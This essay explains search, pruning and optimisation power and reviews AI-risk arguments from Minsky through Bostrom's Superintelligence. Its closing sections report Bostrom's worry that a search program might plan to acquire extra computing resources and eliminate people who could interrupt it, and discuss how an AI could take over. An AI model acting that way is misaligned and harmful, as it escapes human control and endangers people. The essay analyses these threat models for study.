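# Search-space size and optimisation power in arguments about AI risk

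## Search, evaluation and pruning

In computer science, a search goes through a set of possible answers to find one that meets some standard. A route planner searches among routes, and a chess program among moves. Writers on AI risk often say that a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, would search an enormous space of plans and find ones that no human would have thought of. These arguments often rely on the size of the space. Whether size gives a searcher any power depends on how searches work, and AI researchers had developed most of the relevant ideas by the mid-1970s.

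### The parts of a search

A search has three parts. The search space is the set of all candidates that the search could in principle return. A generator produces candidates from that space, and an evaluator scores or tests them. The evaluator may be a rule, a statistical model, a person, or the world, as when an engineer builds a prototype and sees whether it breaks. An evaluator that only passes or fails candidates, such as a proof checker, is called a verifier.

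Newell and Simon (1976), who had built some of the first AI programs, defined stating a problem as specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions. Solving the problem then means generating something that passes the test. Having the test does not provide the generator. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but this does not help them produce only moves that lead to it.

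The more knowledge a generator contains, the less search is needed. Newell and Simon's example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One generator could produce numbers and substitute each into the equation until one fits. Another could subtract CX from both sides, then subtract B, then divide by A − C, and reach the answer without producing any wrong candidates. Both have the same search space, the set of all numbers. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. A system with enough knowledge can go directly to the goal, and it has to search where its knowledge is insufficient.

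### Plans, hypotheses and programs

Arguments about AI risk refer to at least three search spaces, which are easy to confuse. All three appear in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The essay considers drawing a plan at random from "the space of all writable plans". It describes the hypothesis space of the Go program AlphaGo as containing only sequences of Go positions, whereas a scientist's would contain states of the physical universe. It also describes AI development as an algorithm that finds a general intelligence somewhere in "program-space".

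Spaces of plans, hypotheses and designs need different evaluators. A plan is a sequence of actions, which a searcher can judge only by carrying it out or predicting its effects. A hypothesis is a claim about the world, which a searcher can check against data. A searcher can test a design or program by building and running it. A claim about the size of one space does not carry over to the others. For example, the large number of possible programs is little evidence about how well any particular program will search among plans.

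*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space for elements that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training algorithms qualify because they search among possible settings of a neural network's parameters, and planning algorithms qualify because they search among plans. A trained network might also be a planner, in which case the training search has produced a second search with its own space and objective. The definition excludes things that work well without searching, such as a bottle cap, which is good at keeping water in a bottle only because the person who designed it did the searching.

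### Combinatorial explosion

The search spaces in arguments about AI risk are huge because each candidate has many parts. If a plan has D steps and each step offers B options, there are $B^D$ possible plans. With ten options per step, six steps give a million plans and twenty steps give $10^{20}$. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

Marvin Minsky observed in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that every well-defined problem is in one sense trivial, because an exhaustive search, which examines every candidate, must eventually find any solution that exists. But he noted that the paths through a game of checkers involve about $10^{40}$ choices of move and those through chess about $10^{120}$, and that a parallel computer made of every particle in the galaxy could not search all the chess paths in any reasonable time. He therefore saw the size of the space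 as the obstacle, and was interested in how to avoid searching most of it.

### A lock with twenty switches

A lock with 20 up-or-down switches has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, settings, and one of them opens it. If the lock gives no sign other than opening or staying shut, each failed try rules out one setting and leaves the others equally likely. A burglar will on average have to try about half of them, some 524,000, which takes six days at one try a second.

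Now suppose that each switch clicks when it is in the right position. The burglar pushes the first switch up. If it clicks, the burglar leaves it there. Otherwise, the right position must be down. Each test settles one switch, so 20 tests are enough for all 20.

With 40 switches, the clicking lock takes 40 tests. The silent lock has about 1.1 trillion settings and takes about 550 billion tries on average, which is more than 17,000 years at the same pace.

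Adding clicks to a lock changes the feedback, but not the search space or the setting that opens it. With 20 switches there are about a million candidate settings. A failed try on the silent lock eliminates one of them, while a click (or its absence) eliminates half of those remaining, so 20 halvings leave only one. No method limited to yes-or-no answers can guarantee success with fewer than 20, because 19 answers distinguish only $2^{19}$ cases. Each halving provides one bit of information. Bits are also the unit of optimisation power, which measures how improbable an equally good result would be without optimisation.

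Feedback can also be more or less detailed. If the lock clicked only when a whole block of five switches was right, the burglar would need at most 4 × 32 = 128 tests. With blocks of ten, the maximum would be 2 × 1,024 = 2,048, much more than 20 but still a tiny fraction of a million.

The original version of this example is a safe in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so opening it by blind trial takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting, the average falls to 500. Simon thought human problem solving worked in much the same way, with signs of partial progress in place of the clicks. He also told a parable about two watchmakers who are often interrupted by phone calls while assembling watches of about 1,000 parts each. One man's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever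 he puts it down, while the other builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. Simon calculated that if an interruption comes once in every hundred parts, the man without sub-assemblies takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

Simon named previous experience as another source of selectivity. In the lock example, a burglar who knows that the owner never leaves more than three switches up has 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 settings to try, even if the lock makes no sound.

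Without clicks or any such knowledge, intelligence does not help a searcher open the lock. Newell and Simon described the general case, in which solutions are scattered through a space so that no information favours one place over another. No searcher can then show more intelligence than any other, though one may have better luck. A searcher needs structure, meaning regularity that makes one candidate's score evidence about the scores of others. It must also be able to detect that structure and change what it generates in response. A superintelligent burglar would do no better per try on the silent lock than a child. It might drill through the door or bribe the owner instead, but it would then be searching a different space, one where it does get feedback.

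### Pruning a game tree

Pruning means discarding a whole group of candidates without examining each one. The standard example comes from programs for two-player games. Such a program searches a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the far end, and works backwards. It takes the highest score at its own turns, on the assumption that the opponent will take the lowest at theirs. This procedure is called minimax.

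Middlesex University's lecture notes *Alpha-Beta Pruning* contain about the smallest useful example. The program has three moves, here labelled A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The letters x, y, z and w stand for scores the program has not yet worked out.

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, x, y | at most 2 |
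| C | 1, z, w | at most 1 |

The program examines A in full and finds that it is worth 3, since the opponent will pick the reply that leads to 3. It then finds that the first reply to B leads to a 2. The opponent would choose a reply leading to x or y instead only if that value were lower than 2, so B can't be worth more than 2. Since A is worth 3, the program can drop B without examining the other replies. It drops C after one reply for the same reason, so it finds that A is the best move after scoring five of the nine end positions.

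The alpha-beta rule applies this reasoning throughout a tree of any depth. The program keeps two numbers: alpha, the score it has already secured, and beta, the score to which the opponent can already limit it. The program abandons a branch once the branch's value can no longer fall between the two. *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm* (Hart and Edwards, 1961), an early MIT memo on the rule, works through a tree with 40 end positions, of which the program has to examine 27.

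Their memo also states how much the rule can reduce the search. A tree with b branches at every point and n moves of look-ahead has $b^n$ end positions. At best, for even n, alpha-beta examines $2b^{n/2} - 1$ of them. (The Middlesex tree, with b = 3 and n = 2, is a best case, because alpha-beta examines only 5 of its end positions.) A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead gives 1,500,625 end positions, of which alpha-beta might need to examine only 2,449.

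That best case requires the program to try the strongest move first at every point. If it had tried the Middlesex moves in the order C, B, A, with x and y above 2 and z and w above 1, it would have had to score all nine positions. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, the ideal order halves the exponent, while a random order cuts it by only about a quarter on average. How much pruning helps therefore depends partly on having some prior idea of which moves are good. Even with the ideal order, the work still grows exponentially with depth, so the program can look only about twice as far ahead for the same work.

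Alpha-beta always returns the value a full minimax search would have returned. Many programs have also used a riskier method, forward pruning, which drops moves that merely look unpromising. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, called it error-prone because the program may discard the key move near the top of the tree, though he saw the appeal of a much smaller tree. Neither method corrects a bad evaluator, so if wrong scores at the end of the tree lead full minimax to a wrong move, alpha-beta will reach a wrong move too, in less time.

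### Heuristics and hill-climbing

A rule such as "look at captures first" is a heuristic, which Minsky defined as any method or trick that makes a problem-solving system more efficient. A heuristic can be worth using even if it sometimes fails, as long as it improves performance overall.

Hill-climbing is a very common heuristic. The searcher starts from some candidate, makes small changes, and keeps those that raise the score, until no small change helps. If the lock had a display showing how many switches were right, the burglar could flip them one at a time and keep every flip that raised the number. Hill-climbing is appealing, as Minsky explained, because the effort of finding the way up grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, while the number of candidates grows exponentially.

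Hill climbing only works well in some search spaces, though. It can get stuck on a false peak, a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours but far below the best. Minsky thought that hard problems usually had a worse defect, which is that most small changes don't affect the score and the few that do change it a lot. He called the flat regions "mesas". The silent lock is an extreme case, because all but one of its million settings score the same.

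He also pointed out that a perfectly reliable way of telling which of two candidates is better does not, by itself, improve on exhaustive search. The searcher can rank the candidates it has already tried, but the ranking helps it choose what to try next only if good candidates resemble one another in some way it can use.

### The best available and the best found

People easily confuse whether a larger search space contains a better candidate with whether a search will find one. Adding candidates without removing any cannot make the best one worse, because the old best is still there. But a searcher with a fixed budget may do better or worse in the larger space.

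A burglar with 1,000 tries at the silent lock with 20 switches has about a one in a thousand chance of opening it. Suppose the room also holds the 40-switch lock, which guards ten times as much money, and the burglar picks settings at random from both locks together. Nearly all the tries now go to the larger lock, and the chance of opening either one falls to about one in 550 million. A burglar who can tell the two locks apart can ignore the new one and be no worse off, but that takes some knowledge of the search space. If both locks click, 60 tests open both, so adding the larger lock only helps the burglar.

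A larger search space may also have the same spread of quality as a smaller one. In that case, the best of 1,000 random draws from a trillion candidates will on average be about as good as the best of 1,000 draws from a million. The trillion may include something far better than anything in the million, but the larger space doesn't make a random searcher more likely to find something that good. To do better, the searcher needs more draws or some way of telling where to draw from.

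## What writers on superintelligence said about search before 2014

Early AI researchers mostly looked for better ways to choose which candidates to try, because they expected little from trying more candidates alone. The first writers on superintelligence knew this work, but they asked what would happen once machines could improve machines, and they disagreed about what would make such a machine powerful.

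### Dividing a problem into parts

Minsky considered a problem of 20 steps with ten options at each, which gives $10^{20}$ possible sequences. If the searcher can name four evenly spaced intermediate goals, the problem becomes five searches of four steps each. Each search has 10,000 sequences, so the total is 50,000. Even a planner that chose bad goals a million times before finding good ones, at 50,000 trials per attempt, would need only about one two-billionth of the trials in the undivided search. Minsky concluded that practically any ability to plan is worth having if the problem is hard.

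Intermediate goals help a search in the same way as the clicks in the lock, except that the searcher has to find them. One way to find them is to solve a simplified version of the problem first. Mathematicians, for instance, often sketch a proof assuming that every integral and limit converges, then go back and justify each step. If the sketch is sound, the sizes of the searches for the separate steps add instead of multiplying.

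Minsky also described a program that worked without intermediate goals, Friedberg's program-writing program from the late 1950s. It generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer and ran each one. When one succeeded, it raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. The tasks were as simple as computing the logical AND of two bits. The program learned to solve some of them, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. One cause was that it changed only one instruction at a time, so it wandered on the flat regions that Minsky called mesas. Another was that an instruction is useful only in combination with others, so a success is little evidence about any single one. Friedberg's method did worse than blind search because it assumed structure that the space of programs didn't have. The researchers had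 real success only when they broke the tasks into parts and had the machine solve them in order.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). It names one general cause for the field's disappointments: researchers had not recognised the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill thought that in theorem proving the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers. The arithmetic supports this for exhaustive search, since with ten options at each step, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further.

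Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when their designers had built in a lot of detailed knowledge of one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings. Its designers had carefully studied how structures and readings are related. He thought a general-purpose problem solver was as remote as ever. His report damaged British confidence in AI for almost a decade.

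John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language LISP, disputed much of this. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that by a heuristic they usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had briefly hoped for too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. Lighthill saw the need for detailed knowledge as a setback for AI, since the intelligence came from the people who supplied the knowledge, but McCarthy thought finding ways to represent knowledge in a program was one of the main problems AI research was meant to solve.

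Exhaustive methods sometimes beat selective ones. In the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic by working backwards from the theorem with the help of heuristics. The logician Hao Wang then showed that mechanical procedures could prove the same theorems with far less computing, and would eventually prove anything provable in that system. Minsky replied that Wang's methods couldn't use earlier results and so would slow down badly on harder problems. Still, selective search doesn't always take less computing, because on a small enough problem, choosing what to search can take more computing than it saves.

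### Where a chess program gets its strength

These researchers used chess as a test but disagreed about what it showed. The best programs of the early 1970s played at the level of an experienced English club player. Lighthill attributed what success they had mainly to the evaluator, a position-scoring formula that people had built entirely from human knowledge of the game. He thought the computer contributed speed and reliability in looking a few moves ahead.

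McCarthy replied that the first chess programmers had believed this too, but that experiments had shown otherwise. When a program made a mistake, it had usually failed to examine a line of play, and less often had misjudged the position at the end of one. Choosing which part of the tree to examine mattered more than the evaluator, and newer programs often had simpler evaluators than the early ones.

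Minsky had already described better evaluation and deeper search as substitutes for each other. He thought that a program whose evaluator only counted the pieces would play a devastating game if it could look 20 levels deep, but probably would not play brilliantly at six levels, roughly the limit of the largest computers in 1960. With 35 moves in each position, going from six levels to 20 takes about 64 billion times as much work, even with the best possible alpha-beta pruning.

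Newell and Simon preferred to build chess knowledge into programs. They reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches before choosing a move, while programs might explore a million. They suggested that a master recognises about 50,000 patterns of pieces, each linked to moves worth considering. They thought it increasingly unlikely that brute-force search would produce good chess.

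In *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion among computer-chess researchers, one contributor complained that faster programs play better, because this encourages people to spend their time making a move generator 10% faster instead of writing programs that learn. More search did make chess programs stronger, but chess is unusually well suited to search. The rules are exact and the whole board is visible, so a program can work out exactly what position a line of play leads to. A planner in the real world has to predict the results of its actions, and its errors are likely to accumulate as the plan gets longer.

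### Good's intelligence explosion

Most later writers start from an argument made by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

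Good's argument requires that better designs exist and that each machine can find them. A large design space makes it more plausible that better designs exist, since it has room for more good candidates, but it doesn't make it more plausible that a machine can find them. For that, Good relied on the machine's skill as a designer, and his argument would work equally well in a small space with enough room for improvement.

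Irving John Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to work partly through groups of cells that act together, as he supposed the brain does. In other passages, collected on organism.earth's page of his quotes, he said that computers would probably send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still have to do a great many things in parallel. He also thought that representing meaning would be an important economy for the machine, especially in long-term recall.

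Good declined to guess what principles the later machines, which other machines would design, would use. The surprise in this part of his argument comes from the gap in ability between the designer and the person guessing, and it doesn't require a large search space. For example, a club chess player often fails to predict a grandmaster's next move, even though there are only about 35 legal moves.

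### Bostrom on hardware and learning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentioned exhaustive search only in passing. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described a project to get ten trillion operations per second from a hundred thousand volunteers' computers. He noted that this approach works best for tasks that are easy to run in parallel, such as breaking a code by searching through all the possibilities. Each computer can search its own block of keys independently.

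Such a project can search a great many keys, but each added switch doubles the number of possible keys. If testing a key took one operation, the volunteers' computers could test about $3 \times 10^{20}$ keys in a year, enough to open any silent lock with 68 switches. A thousand times as many computers could open any silent lock with 78 switches in the same time.

Bostrom's case for superintelligence rested instead on hardware and learning. He estimated that the human brain performs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008; one did in 2005. For software, he proposed that machines might learn as children do, using a small number of learning rules copied from the brain. Human-level AIs would then help to build better ones. Once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its program or its network's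 connection strengths instead of training, so they would not have to repeat a search that had already succeeded.

Bostrom and Lighthill explained the same failures differently. Bostrom blamed hardware, since the machines of the 1970s had about as much computing power as an insect. Lighthill thought extra power would do little good. Both can be right about different programs. More computing power lets a program that searches exhaustively look only a few steps further ahead, but it may let a program that learns find structure that makes most of the search unnecessary. In 1998 this was still largely a hope. Bostrom noted that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, became dramatically slower as networks grew. Developers now use it to train networks many orders of magnitude larger.

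### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to far surpass everyone else. MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

Yudkowsky treated natural selection and human designers as processes that search for designs. Natural selection generates candidates by varying existing organisms and evaluates them by whether they reproduce, so every intermediate form has to survive. An engineer can change many parts at once, predict what will happen, and drop a bad idea without building it. Both search the same space of physically possible wings, so in principle they could arrive at the same one. The engineer gets there sooner by generating better candidates and evaluating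 them with less work.

He also distinguished improving a design from improving the process that produces designs. Natural selection produced the human brain, which designs things much faster. People then invented writing and science, but they went on thinking with the same kind of brain. An AI might be able to rewrite the methods it thinks with and then use the new methods to look for further improvements.

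Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first takes 1,000 days to find and each improvement doubles the speed of the search. If all improvements are equally hard to find, the waits are 1,000 days, 500, 250 and so on, and even an infinite series would finish within 2,000 days. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last, every one takes 1,000 days and progress doesn't accelerate. The size of the design space doesn't determine which case is real.

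Hanson doubted that any small group could get far ahead of everyone else this way. He imagined a company, UberTool, that would secretly use its tools to improve one another until it was ready to take over the world economy. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone what such tools would look like, but his team doesn't seem to have become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

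Hanson explained this by arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. He took a similar view of minds, and put more weight on what they know than on their architecture. He therefore had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff had spent years entering facts and rules by hand.

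Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs or changes its own structure. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools changed how his team worked but left their brains as they were. Hanson said he still didn't see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Engelbart's story is good evidence that tools which improve other tools are not enough for a takeover, but weaker evidence about a system that can also improve whatever does the thinking, because no such system was involved.

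Hanson listed "lumpy design" among the factors favouring a runaway winner, and it is close to the central point of disagreement. Design is lumpy when quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. If improvements to AI are lumpy, whoever finds the big ones first can get far ahead. If progress instead takes thousands of small improvements, a single project is unlikely to find most of them, and rivals can copy many of those it does find. Lumpiness depends on how good designs are distributed in the search space, so it can differ between two spaces of the same size.

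### Returns on more thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reframed the dispute as a question about returns on investment, asking how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to. With k below one, a chain reaction dies out. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky then described three views people have held about AI, corresponding to a k well below one, slightly above one and far above one.

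On the first view, self-improvement stalls. Most search spaces are exponentially large and searchers soon run out of easy finds, so an amount of work w yields a gain of only about log(w). For example, an exhaustive searcher with ten options at each step can look six steps ahead with a million trials, because the base-10 logarithm of a million is six. Reinvesting that gain hardly helps, since the logarithm of 1,000,006 is about 6.000003.

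The fizzle argument against an intelligence explosion is unusual in relying directly on the size of search spaces. Its weak point is the assumption that an AI trying to improve itself would get about as little guidance as a burglar trying settings on a silent lock. On a lock that clicks, doubling the work doubles the number of switches the burglar can set, and Minsky's intermediate goals also avoid most of the exponential growth in work. To show that returns are logarithmic, one would have to show that good AI designs provide few such clues.

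The second view, which Yudkowsky tentatively attributed to Hanson, is that growth will speed up gradually. The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially, and AIs would join it as additional workers. No single AI would contribute more than a small part of the progress in computer science.

The third view is that there will be an intelligence explosion, and the main evidence for it comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If every further gain in intelligence required exponentially more search, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky added that people had made all their discoveries since then without enlarging or redesigning their brains, whereas an AI could enlarge or redesign itself. He called this version of the evolutionary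 argument incredibly oversimplified.

The evolutionary record counts against the claim that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more work. Natural selection can't plan ahead, yet it produced better brains by small steps, so that part of the space of brain designs must have had a good deal of structure. The record is much weaker evidence about designs beyond the human brain, or about software. It also doesn't show that the size of the space helped, because a hill-climbing search benefits from having an uphill path nearby, however large or small the rest of the landscape is.

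Yudkowsky also listed the performance of chess programs over time among the phenomena people have cited as evidence on returns, and it can support either side. Even with ideal pruning, each extra level of look-ahead in chess takes about six times as much work, so exponential growth in computing power has produced only a steady increase in depth. By that measure, the returns look poor. But human players were improving far more slowly, and the steady increase was enough for a program to beat the world champion in 1997. Programs can therefore overtake people despite logarithmic returns if computing power keeps growing and searching a little deeper improves performance enough.

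### Small targets in large spaces

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space, such as one of designs or possible futures. Car parts arranged at random would almost never form a car that drives, so a working car shows that something selected among the possible arrangements. That year he also proposed measuring this selection in bits.

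The size of a search space helps determine how difficult the target is to hit, and so how impressive a hit is, but a larger space doesn't make a mind more powerful. A silent lock with 40 switches is harder to open than one with 20, so a burglar who opens it has shown more ability.

None of these writers argued that a large space by itself makes a searcher powerful. Newell and Simon mentioned a machine for which size would no longer be an obstacle. It would search an exponentially growing tree in parallel, taking the same time for each additional level however many branches there were. With a good enough evaluator, it could take full advantage of whatever a larger space contained. Newell and Simon set it aside because real systems have limited resources. Bostrom pointed out that even a civilisation spreading through space would face a limit. If nothing travels faster than light, its computing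 power can grow in the long run only in proportion to the cube of time, so an exponentially growing tree will eventually outgrow it.

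## Search in Bostrom's Superintelligence and the objection from hard problems

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), the best-known book on its subject, treats the size of search spaces mainly as an obstacle. Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could decide humanity's fate, and that its makers would probably get only one chance to give it acceptable goals. He discusses search when explaining why early AI disappointed, estimating how hard it would be to evolve an intelligent program, and warning about AI systems meant only to answer questions. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt replied that a superintelligent program may well exist in the space of programs, but nobody knows how to find it. Others have argued more broadly that many problems are too hard for any computer, so AI cannot get far ahead of people.

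### Why early programs failed on larger problems

Bostrom writes that many early AI programs did well on simple problems and failed on slightly harder ones, partly because they relied on something like exhaustive search. His example is a program that looks for proofs in a system with five axioms and one rule of inference. For a proof of five lines, it can list all $5^5$ = 3,125 combinations and check each one. A proof of 50 lines has $5^{50}$ combinations, or about $8.9 \times 10^{34}$. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need almost three billion billion years to check them all.

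Bostrom writes that the remedy is to use "algorithms that exploit structure in the target domain and take advantage of prior knowledge". Nine of Minsky's intermediate goals would split the long proof into ten stretches of five lines, and the program would have to check only 31,250 combinations.

Researchers have beaten the explosion completely in checkers, where Minsky had counted about $10^{40}$ choices of move. Bostrom reports that Jonathan Schaeffer's team produced a program that always makes the best possible move. It combines alpha-beta pruning with a stored database of 39 trillion endgame positions. (Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.)

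Bostrom also discusses evolutionary search, which helped to revive interest in AI in the 1990s. An evolutionary program keeps a population of candidates, varies them at random, and uses a fitness function to decide which survive. This can produce solutions that no engineer would have thought of, but it needs a good way of encoding the candidates. Without one, the search "tends to meander endlessly in a vast search space" or gets stuck at a local optimum.

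The encoding matters because it determines which candidates are neighbours. If the lock with 20 switches has a display that counts the correct ones, a burglar can soon open it by flipping one switch at a time. Now suppose the burglar can reach the switches only through buttons that each flip some unknown set of ten. The lock still has the same million settings with the same scores, but most presses will undo about as much as they fix, and hill-climbing will usually stall well before all the switches are correct.

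### A perfect reasoner that no computer could run

Bostrom describes a perfect Bayesian agent, an ideal that practical AI methods approximate. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible world, or complete way things could turn out. Simpler worlds get higher probabilities. When the agent observes something, it sets the probability of every world that contradicts the observation to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. For each possible action, it works out how probable each world would be if it took that action, multiplies each probability by how desirable the world is, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

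No physical computer could do this. Bostrom gives the example of worlds that consist of a single screen with 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each either on or off. There are $2^{1,000,000}$ such worlds, a number with about 301,000 digits, which is more than all the computations he expects ever to take place in the observable universe. He therefore describes AI research as a quest for shortcuts that give up some accuracy or generality to make the computation feasible.

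Unlimited computing would remove this obstacle, but the agent would still need information. An ideal Bayesian burglar who knew nothing about the owner's habits would need, on average, as many tries at the silent lock as any other burglar. The agent also depends heavily on its prior. If it gave every possible screen the same probability, it could see that 999,999 pixels were on and still think the last one was equally likely to be on or off.

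### Repeating evolution on a computer

Natural selection produced human brains, so engineers might be able to produce intelligent programs by running a similar process in software. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing this would take, and Bostrom repeats the estimate in *Superintelligence*.

They assume that the expensive part would be evaluating the candidates, which means simulating nervous systems. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes $10^{24}$ neurons, and the authors multiply by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models can take 10,000 times as many as that, while more abstract ones can take a thousandth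 as many as the simple model. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, they conclude, a computer would need to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. (Multiplying out these inputs puts the lower end nearer $10^{34}$, which makes the task harder still.)

The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations per second. Computers had been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would add a factor of about $10^{15}$, enough to reach only the bottom of the range.

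Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, however. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. Much of the selection is for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a designed search could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they couldn't say whether it would be five, ten or 25. A saving of 25 would reduce the low estimate to a million operations per second, far less than a phone can do, while a saving of five would leave the high estimate at $10^{39}$. Bostrom accepts that we can't infer much from such a wide range about how hard human-level AI would be to build or when to expect it.

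The estimate also assumes that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom describe one scenario in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce them, and another in which no such path exists and only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life succeeds. In either scenario, every civilisation that asks about its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, so this finding does not show which scenario is true. In the book's milder example, if one planet in $10^{30}$ succeeds, engineers might have to run the entire simulation $10^{30}$ times.

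People disagree about what they can infer from their own existence. Suppose that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but had only a one in 100 chance after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Here that favours tails by 100 to one, which makes heads and tails equally likely again.

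Shulman and Bostrom argue that the self-indication assumption, applied to evolution, makes the scenario of extreme luck almost impossible to believe, whatever biologists discover. They note that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from so little evidence. On the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence for or against extreme luck, so biological evidence has to settle the matter.

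The most useful evidence comes from intelligent animals outside the human line, because observers aren't bound to find them, as they are to find that their own ancestors became intelligent. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. This makes it less likely that those abilities required extraordinary luck. Nervous systems may still have required it, since they evolved only once, and so may the last step to human-level intelligence, since no other surviving animal has taken it.

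### Searches that return something unintended

In chapter 10, Bostrom considers the proposal that a superintelligence could be a tool, such as a program that answers questions, rather than an agent with goals of its own. In the extreme case, programmers would only write down a formal criterion of success, and the machine would search for something that meets it. Bostrom expects such a machine to use heuristics to "discover structure in the space of possible solutions", rather than to succeed by trying a huge number of candidates.

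One danger is that the search finds a solution that is "not just unexpected but radically unintended". A user might ask for a plan to achieve some outcome, carry it out, and cause a disaster that fits the wording of the request, even if the machine itself takes no action. As small-scale evidence, Bostrom describes electronic circuits that evolutionary search designed in ways that surprised the researchers.

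This danger comes from the difference between the criterion and what the user wants. A larger search space is likely to contain more plans that meet the criterion but defeat its purpose, and also more plans that the user would be happy with. The plan the machine returns depends on how it generates and ranks candidates. In Bostrom's example, that plan is the "first idea that the superintelligence discovers" that meets the criterion. A machine that starts from the kinds of plans people make will probably find a different plan first than one that combines actions at random.

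Bostrom also worries that a sophisticated program might begin by planning its search, including what to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. Its plan could start with "the acquisition of additional computational resources and the elimination of potential interrupters", meaning people. The program could choose this plan without its programmers giving it any desire for power, as long as the plan scored well on the chance of finding a solution in time.

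For this to happen, the program's possible work plans have to include actions in the outside world. A route planner also chooses which roads to examine first, but its only candidate plans are orders in which to examine roads, so it will never produce a plan to buy another computer, however long it runs. An AI agent that can run commands and send messages has a wider range of possible plans, and if it can also predict what those actions will achieve, Bostrom's worry applies to it much more directly.

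Bostrom thought the search programs of 2014 were safe because they were too weak to find a plan for taking over the world. To have a chance of thinking of one, a program would probably need a model of the world about as rich and realistic as a normal adult's. Because of the combinatorial explosion, he wrote, the weaknesses of known methods "cannot realistically be overcome simply by pouring on more computing power". His case for danger therefore rests on machines becoming much better at representing the world and judging plans. He suggested that building an agent on purpose might be safer, with its values kept separate from its beliefs so that people could at least inspect the values.

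### The Library of Turing

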